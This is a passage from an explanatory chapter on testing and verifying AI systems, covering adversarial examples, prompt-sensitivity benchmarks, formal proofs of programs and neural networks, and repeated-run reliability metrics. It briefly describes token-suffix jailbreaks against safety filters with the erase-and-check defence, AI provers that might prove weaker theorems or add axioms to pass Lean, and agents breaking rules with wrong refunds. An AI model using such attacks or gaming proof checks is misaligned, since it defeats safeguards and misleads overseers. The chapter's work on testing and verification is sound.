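Neural networks can fail in ways that nobody could find by reading their weights. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changes too small for people to see could make an image network mislabel a photograph it had previously labelled correctly. One network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Other networks often mislabelled the same altered images, even some networks trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one network.

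An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published the best-known one, an altered photo of a panda. A network identified the original as a panda with 58 percent confidence, but after a change invisible to people, it classified the photo as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. They argued that such errors arise because an image consists of many numbers, and changes too small to notice in each number can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction.

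Random changes of the same size rarely cause such errors because their effects mostly cancel out. Adversarial examples are therefore mainly a concern when somebody is trying to deceive the system. Blur, fog and camera noise also occur in ordinary use, and in 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a version of the ImageNet test set with 15 such corruptions, each at five strengths. Newer networks made fewer errors on the corrupted images than older ones, but mainly because they were more accurate on clean images. Corruption reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced that of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

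Training on corrupted images helps, but it may help only with the kinds of corruption used in training. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of distortion could beat people at recognising images distorted that way, but did very badly on other kinds. A developer who trains a system on the same alterations that evaluators use can therefore pass the test without making the system much more robust in general. Testing also cannot rule out harmful changes that nobody tried, because that would take a mathematical proof.

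### Testing without an answer key

Labelled images come with a right answer, and blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change it. For many other inputs nobody knows the right answer. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, gets around this by checking a relation between two outputs. A standard illustration uses the sine function, for which

sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*)

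A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still test a program that computes sines by running it on 1 and on π − 1, which have the same sine. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

The same idea applies to the antibiotic adviser. Suppose a doctor asks: "A 70-year-old woman has a bladder infection. Her eGFR is 25. Is nitrofurantoin suitable?" The eGFR is an estimate of kidney function, and 25 is very low. The table gives three rewordings of this question.

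| Change | New wording | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand and a typing error | "70yo woman, bladder infection, eGFR 25, nitrofurantion ok?" | Same as the original |
| Reversed question | "A 70-year-old woman has a bladder infection. Her eGFR is 25. Is nitrofurantoin unsuitable?" | Opposite of the original |
| A patient's words | "I'm 70 and my doctor says I have a bladder infection. My kidneys work at about a quarter of normal. Can I take nitrofurantoin?" | Same as the original |

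Suppose the adviser answers "no" to the original, "no" to the shorthand, "no" to the reversed question and "yes" to the patient. Two of these answers imply that the drug is suitable and two that it is unsuitable. Whichever is true, the adviser got two out of four wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing any medicine. (Doctors generally avoid nitrofurantoin when the kidneys are this weak.)

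This reasoning gives a minimum error rate for a whole test. When each question has only one right answer and is asked in two versions, at least one answer in every conflicting pair is wrong. If a share *d* of the questions get conflicting answers, the error rate over all the answers is therefore at least *d*/2, so conflicts on 20 percent of questions mean that at least 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The test gives no maximum error rate, because consistent answers can all be wrong. An adviser that always called nitrofurantoin suitable for everybody would pass all three checks, just as a rule base with a tenfold overdose in every rule would pass a check for conflicts.

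Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues combined such relations with ordinary tests in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a language system needs, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city's name with another.
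- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. For example, raising the patient's eGFR from 25 to 90 should not make the adviser more reluctant to recommend nitrofurantoin.

Ribeiro's group used CheckList, which gives testers a list of abilities to check, on commercial programs that classify text as positive or negative. The programs did well on standard benchmarks but misjudged nearly all of a set of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a separate experiment, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many faults. Part of the benefit probably comes from the list itself, because it includes abilities that testers might otherwise forget.

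### How much wording matters to language models

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how much an LLM's accuracy depends on the format of the prompt. Changing only details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between fields shifted one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), later work found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for a larger Llama 2 model. Another study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked first.

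Other early tests changed the order of multiple-choice options or added irrelevant sentences. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) collects several such tests from medicine. Reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the performance of a small Llama 2 model by 20 percent and that of a Mistral model by 38 percent, while GPT-4 was more stable.

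Some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven LLMs, including GPT and Gemini models, with 12 prompt templates. They found that rigid scoring methods often missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a program looks for the letter "B" and the model instead writes the name of the drug listed as option B, the program records an error. A new template can therefore lower the score just by changing how the model phrases its answers. Hua and colleagues concluded that modern LLMs are more robust to changes of template than researchers had believed.

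Models are still sensitive to altered inputs, however. For *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta applied four groups of alterations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. In nearly all the cases they checked, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful alteration in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

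| Model | Typing errors, spacing and missing words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points, which suggests that the best models have largely overcome the extreme sensitivity to format that models showed in 2023. Damaged words still lowered every model's score by at least six points. The small drops for paraphrased questions may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have used the standard language that models handle best.

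As Romanou's group added more typing errors to each prompt, the accuracy of two large open models mostly fell steadily. Combining two different alterations could be much more damaging, and one pair lowered the accuracy of the small Qwen3 8B on MMLU by about 45 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, but its average loss caused by damaged words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

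Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. There is less evidence on newer models, but Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models from as late as May 2026 and found that the latest ones generally handled reworded instructions modestly better.

### Changes that accuracy conceals

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy, which can happen if rewording corrects about as many answers as it spoils. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that two doctors who asked about the same slide in different words might get different diagnoses.

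Romanou and colleagues measure this instability by asking each question in many versions and marking every answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They split the variance of these marks into a part between questions, because some are harder than others, and a part within questions, where the wording makes the difference. Their brittleness score is

average variance within a question / total variance

The two advisers from the first section illustrate the score. Each is right 80 percent of the time, so the total variance for each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Adviser A always fails on the same types of patient. If wording makes no difference to it, all its variance lies between questions, and it scores 0. If adviser B gets each question right in eight out of ten wordings, all its variance lies within questions, and it scores 1. Most of the open models scored around 0.5, and the commercial ones scored above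 about 0.25.

These scores may be too high because Romanou's group ran each version only once, so it could not separate the effect of wording from the usual variation between runs.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test with altered inputs needs a comparison with unaltered ones. The researchers gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). The two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence 72.0 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the conclusions agreed 76.2 percent of the time. Reversing the question therefore accounted for about four of the 28 points of disagreement, and the rest would have occurred anyway.

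The effect was larger in conversations. When a simulated patient pressed a positive view over four messages in one conversation and a negative view in another, agreement averaged 70.7 percent, compared with 78.4 percent when both conversations were positive. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference, perhaps because the models were given the same trial summaries either way.

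### From failures to a failure rate

Any failure that these tests find is real, and developers can try to fix it. To estimate the failure rate in use, evaluators also need to know how often each kind of alteration occurs there, because the rate depends on the mix of questions, as it does on a benchmark. If the adviser fails on 20 percent of questions that misspell a drug's name and 5 percent of the rest, its failure rate would be 12.5 percent on a test in which half the questions contain a misspelling. If doctors misspell the name in only one question out of 20, the rate in use would be 5.75 percent. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, since they may be easy to find deliberately yet almost never occur by accident.

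The best alterations come from watching users. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) advises military testers to build pairs of questions with and without typing errors, varying the number of errors and whether they fall on a key term. She also recommends questions that contain a false assumption, so that the right response is to contradict the user.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested questions reworded as clinicians might write them, with lower case, brand names and abbreviations. These changes moved the share of exactly correct results by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, while typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. A hospital could combine such figures with a count of typing errors in its own doctors' messages. A company whose chatbot takes questions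 from anyone would find it much harder to estimate how often each kind of alteration occurs.

### When the question is no longer the same

Free text also makes it hard to decide whether an alteration should have changed the answer. One precaution is to discard doubtful rewordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked LLMs what they would deal with first in situations such as rain falling on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. After dropping any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, the study found no reliable change in four models across the remaining 262 prompts. The paper cautions that this result doesn't cover arbitrary rewording. Strict screening makes a failure easier to interpret, but it removes the vague and clumsy questions that people really ask.

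Hudson and colleagues point out that when a system writes unrestricted text, checking its answer requires judging whether the text conveys the intended meaning. Yun's group used another LLM to classify each answer as "higher", "lower", "same" or "uncertain", so some of the disagreement they measured may come from that model's mistakes.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) faced both difficulties in *Same Illness, Different Voice* and still found a large effect. They had an LLM retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient with money worries, and a patient who speaks of family, tradition and the body in metaphors. Twelve small open models answered 63.5 percent correctly in the clinician's voice, 54.6 percent in the second and 53.1 percent in the third.

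In one case, a shopkeeper has Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the third version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Only two models were right, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. This is a failure because the patient had said he did not have them.

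Other cases are less clear. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no original fact missing or altered. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long, and most added something that could affect the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy. A model that changes its answer after reading about a remedy may be doing what a good doctor would. The gap was just as large where the patients' versions added little, which suggests that added details don't explain most of it. The researchers could not separate the effect of the patient's voice from that of the higher temperature setting they used to generate those versions.

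They also had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering. This halved the gap, but 34 percent of the summaries of patients' accounts gave an exact age that the patient had not stated.

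## Mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover all of a system's possible inputs, where testing covers only some, because it starts from the program's text or the network's weights instead of from sample runs. A proof about a program shows that for every input that meets condition *P*, the output meets condition *Q*. Together, *P* and *Q* are the specification.

A program that adds up a patient's doses for the day might set a total to zero, then go through the list of doses and add each one to the total. To prove that the result is always the sum of the list, one shows that after *k* steps the total equals the sum of the first *k* doses. This is true at the start, when *k* is zero, and each step keeps it true, so it is true at the end, however long the list is. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing and John von Neumann both proved small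 programs correct this way in the 1940s. Robert Floyd published the general method in 1967.

The proof assumes that the machine can store a total of any size. On a real computer, a large enough total overflows its storage and comes out wrong.

### The dispute over program proofs

By the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped that proof would make software as trustworthy as mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that the effort was bound to fail. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it and use the result, and that hardly anyone checks every logical step. Errors in published proofs can go unnoticed for years. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

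A proof about a program would get no such scrutiny, because it is long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof that nobody will read. They doubted even this would happen, and predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program.

They also objected that nobody can prove a specification right. People's needs are informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails, programmers often adjust the specification to fit the program, or the program to fit the specification, so neither is an independent check on the other.

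Some practitioners were delighted with the paper. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, wrote to thank the journal for explaining why he should not look for proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport thought the paper made some excellent observations but complained in *Letter to the Editor* that it left readers to choose between engineering without verification and the most naive form of verification.

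Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. Ten computer scientists replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that nobody in their field had promised such a guarantee, and they called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had taken the position he was attacking. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

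The logician Jon Barwise explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that the theorems are about a mathematical model of the computer, and that people need ordinary evidence that the real machine matches the model. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge also need evidence that their model matches the real bridge. In the dose example, a model that included the computer's limited storage would have exposed the overflow.

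The disagreement led to a lawsuit, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of these arguments. Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. The chip's promoters advertised a mathematical proof of the design, but the proof covered only some of the steps between the specification and the circuits. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the chip, sued the ministry over the claim in 1991 but went into liquidation before a court could decide what "proof" meant.

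De Millo and colleagues were wrong about what was feasible. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Nobody had to read the whole proof, because a small program called a proof checker verified each step. De Millo and colleagues' objections about the specification have held up much better.

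### Splitting a network into cases

Researchers can apply the same idea to a neural network by stating a range of inputs and a forbidden output. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs max(0, *z*). Such a unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero when *z* is negative (inactive) and *z* itself when *z* is positive (active). Once a solver has determined which units are active, the network reduces to simple sums.

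Suppose a tiny network sets a drug dose from a patient's body weight *w* in kilograms, using two units:

*a* = max(0, *w* − 40)

*b* = max(0, *w* − 80)

dose in milligrams = 100 + 5*a* − 5*b*

The property to prove is that no patient between 30 and 120 kg gets more than 320 mg. A quick estimate takes the worst value of each unit separately. Since *a* is at most 80 and *b* is at least 0, the dose is at most 100 + 400 = 500 mg, which is too high to prove the property. This bound is loose because it combines the *a* of a 120 kg patient with the *b* of a patient under 80 kg, though no patient has both. To get a tighter bound, the solver checks each combination of active and inactive units.

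| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Patients covered | Dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 30 to 40 kg | 100 | 100 mg |
| Active | Inactive | 40 to 80 kg | 100 + 5(*w* − 40) | 300 mg |
| Active | Active | 80 to 120 kg | 100 + 5(*w* − 40) − 5(*w* − 80) | 300 mg |
| Inactive | Active | None | | |

The last case is impossible, because nobody weighs both less than 40 kg and more than 80 kg. In the other cases the dose never exceeds 300 mg, so the property holds for every weight in the range, including fractions of a kilogram that no tester would try. If the limit had been 280 mg, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a 77 kg patient who gets 285 mg.

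### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Every additional unit doubles the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the difficulty is not peculiar to this method. ReLU units can compute logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* or *y* or *z*" equals

1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*)

A network can therefore encode a long list of such conditions, and checking whether any input produces the forbidden output can amount to checking whether all the conditions can be true together. This is a standard NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only moderately with its size. However, this describes the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to check.

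Their solver, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It treats the number going into a unit and the number coming out as separate quantities that may temporarily violate the rule connecting them. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repairs to that unit keep failing.

Katz's group tested its method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system's original table of advice took up about two gigabytes, so engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

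One property covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, with both moving fast. In this situation, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks on which the group tested it, in about eight hours altogether. It needed 52,080 splits in total, although a single network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units.

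Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. For a third property, it ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

The proofs are strong evidence about the situations they cover, though proving ten such properties falls far short of proving that the aircraft will never collide. But the engineers could state each property exactly, because distance, angle and speed are numbers.

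### Larger networks and randomized smoothing

Newer tools first calculate bounds on the output that are much tighter than the 500 mg estimate above, and split units only where the bounds are too loose. They use graphics processors to handle many cases at once. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025.

Since 2022 the competition's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the leading tools can prove or disprove some of its properties. These cover input changes ranging from a change to one pixel to slight changes to the whole image. The difficulty of a proof depends as much on the size of the input range as on the size of the network. A change to one pixel leaves most units active or inactive as they were, so the solver has few cases to check. The competition's transformers,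 which are closer in design to LLMs, have had fewer than 100,000 weights.

Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it only has to run them. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) classify thousands of copies of an image, each with random noise added, and take the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no change to the image smaller than

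*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy. Cohen's group estimated *p* from a sample, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting it too high. Smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee for each image, whereas conformal prediction gives one for the average patient. On ImageNet, 49 percent of test images got the right label with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, each number would move by about a third of one brightness level.

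### Size and specification

LLMs are too large for the exact solvers. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing which units are active no longer makes the network linear. Generating an answer takes hundreds of runs of the network, each depending on the tokens already sampled. Faster computers and better algorithms could reduce these obstacles.

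Better solvers would not remove the other obstacle, which is that nobody can write a specification of a good answer in open-ended text. Suppose a hospital had a perfect solver and wanted to prove that its AI antibiotic adviser never recommends nitrofurantoin to a patient with failing kidneys. It would have to define the set of all texts that describe such a patient, including "my kidneys work at about a quarter of normal". It would also have to define the set of all texts that recommend the drug, excluding those that mention it as a mistake to avoid. A program that could identify these texts correctly would need to interpret medical language about as well as the adviser does. The same problem would arise with a language model small enough for today's solvers.

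Image classifiers already posed a milder form of this problem. Nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a school bus, so researchers take a labelled photograph and prove that no change below a given size alters the label the network assigns. The proof extends an invariance test to every such change, but it doesn't show how the network will classify a new photograph of a bus.

Researchers can still prove narrow properties of systems that contain an LLM. Aounon Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter will miss it. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a set limit. The system refuses if the filter flags any version. If the limit is 20 and an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to the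 end, one version is the original request, so the system refuses every request that the filter would have flagged without the addition. The proof takes two sentences and doesn't depend on the size of the model or require a definition of "harmful" beyond what the filter flags. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the added tokens.

### Proving the output

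The best answer to both obstacles is to prove that the model's output is correct instead of verifying the model. An LLM writes a program or a theorem together with a formal proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that hallucinations don't matter, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. As long as the checker works, an unreliable model wastes computing time but does not get invalid proofs accepted.

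In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. In 2026, Claude agents wrote a complete proof in the language of the proof assistant Lean, based on a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days and 13 million lines. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and about 7 percent of the final proof comes from those failed attempts. Lean checked every line, including those, so the early failures don't count against the result.

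The proof is also 650 times as long as the 20,000-line verification that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, accepts that it proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. But mathematicians still want proofs they can follow. When Anthropic (2026) published a new result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, it released a formal proof with a paper and a shorter informal version, and later revised the paper for clarity.

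Interest in proving software correct has also grown. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes this mainly to AI coding, which produces programs that no person fully understands and also makes proofs easier to write. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, and turned each test's expected result into a statement about all inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for running such tests.

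EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude also patched bugs it found during the work.

The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while a library can avoid crashing and still return wrong results. Still, the effort required has fallen greatly, and the years of work each project took were the main reason few people outside specialised fields used proof.

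This approach would work for some parts of the hospital's antibiotic adviser. An LLM could write the program that calculates doses, with a proof that no dose exceeds the limit for the patient's kidney function. It could also write the code that blocks drugs on the patient's allergy list, with a proof that no order bypasses the block. The choice between two suitable antibiotics cannot be proved correct in this way, because it depends on judgments about an incomplete record.

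### What remains outside the proof

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but is not reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term. A proof that Lean accepts may not establish the intended result, because an AI system could prove a weaker theorem than the one requested or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the intended statements in separate files and using another program to compare the finished proof with them. Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

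The gap Fetzer described between the model and the machine also remains. The library proofs assume a single-threaded program and a particular mathematical description of the processor and of Linux. The Ethereum Foundation's review of a different set of Lean proofs lists similar assumptions, including that people translated the processor's official specification correctly. Neural network verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this difference to find altered images that fooled a network on inputs where a verifier had declared it safe.

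The most serious gap is between the specification and what people wanted. A program that always returns a dose of zero satisfies "never exceeds 320 mg". Experts often make subtler mistakes of this kind. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that asks AI systems to write Lean programs with proofs. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. A system could prove that its program meets one of these specifications and still have solved the wrong problem, just as an expert system's rules could be consistent but wrong.

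AI systems can also write specifications, but the old objection about independence then applies again. *The proof is in the spec* (2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 turn existing software into formal models, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who wrote the paper, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish that the code is correct. If an AI system derives the specification from the code, it may copy a mistake into the specification, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake.

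Someone who knows what the program is for therefore has to read the specification, which is harder the longer it is. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can compare it with the original in a minute and ignore the 13 million lines that follow. A specification for the French railway's payroll would have included more than 3,000 pay rates, and somebody who knew the railway's agreements with its staff would have had to check every one.

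## Running the same task many times

Nobody can yet prove that an LLM will choose well between two suitable antibiotics, so evaluators have to run it on patients' records and judge the answers. One run per patient was enough for MYCIN, which applied fixed rules in a fixed order and so gave the same advice whenever a doctor entered the same facts. A fitted formula, such as the Korean antibiotic model, also gives the same result every time. But an LLM may recommend a different drug on the second run, just as the models in Yun's study sometimes changed their conclusions when asked the same question twice. Evaluators therefore need to run an LLM repeatedly on each record to learn how often it gives each answer.

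### Variation at temperature zero

Most of this variation comes from the random draw of each token. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, but answers from LLM services still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding and server load.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An LLM computes its token scores from a huge number of such sums.

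The order changes because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers had assumed the cause was that a graphics processor works on thousands of sums at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last digit. A doctor's question may go through in a large batch at noon and a small one at night, which slightly changes the token scores. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

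To see how often this happens, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, so a count of distinct texts can make a model look less reliable than it is. Rounding can also affect whether an answer is right, especially in models that write out long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought in these models and change their accuracy. Changing the number or type of graphics processors can also change their accuracy.

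Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running LLMs, built on this work to guarantee repeatable answers too.

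A hospital with such a system could reproduce any past answer exactly, which would help it investigate a mistake. But the answers would be no more likely to be right. If two drugs are nearly tied, the system will always pick the same one for a given prompt, but a doctor who writes "pt" instead of "patient" may still get the other. To find near-ties, evaluators have to vary the wording or raise the temperature and run the case again.

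### At least one success, or no failures

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over the tasks.

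Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every task. The steady agent always succeeds on nine out of ten tasks and always fails on the other one.

| | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| Steady agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Pass@*k* is the right measure when it is easy to identify a successful try. A model that writes formal proofs needs only one valid proof, because a proof checker will reject the invalid ones. Pass^*k* is more useful when there is no easy way to tell which answer is right, as when a doctor has eight conflicting prescriptions. It is also more useful for a customer-service agent that should treat the same refund request the same way every time.

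Despite its pass^8 of 0.43, the erratic agent should do as well as the steady one over a day of varied work. If eight different tasks are drawn at random from a large pool, each agent has a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 chance of completing all of them. The steady agent's advantage, like adviser A's in the first section, is that its failures are predictable.

With only a few runs, evaluators estimate pass^*k* as the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. The five runs form ten possible pairs, and six of these contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

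### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton included repeated runs in a broader study of agents. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, found four recurring dimensions of reliability, and defined twelve metrics to cover them.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
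| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent avoids breaking rules, and how severe its violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answer keys had no known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model had that setting. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, renamed database fields, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

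Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because a rare disaster would barely affect the average.

Some dimensions also improved more than others. Recent models were better calibrated and broke far fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents already handled failed tool calls well. Consistency improved little. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a task could vary widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

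For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share *p* of a task's runs that succeeded and calculate

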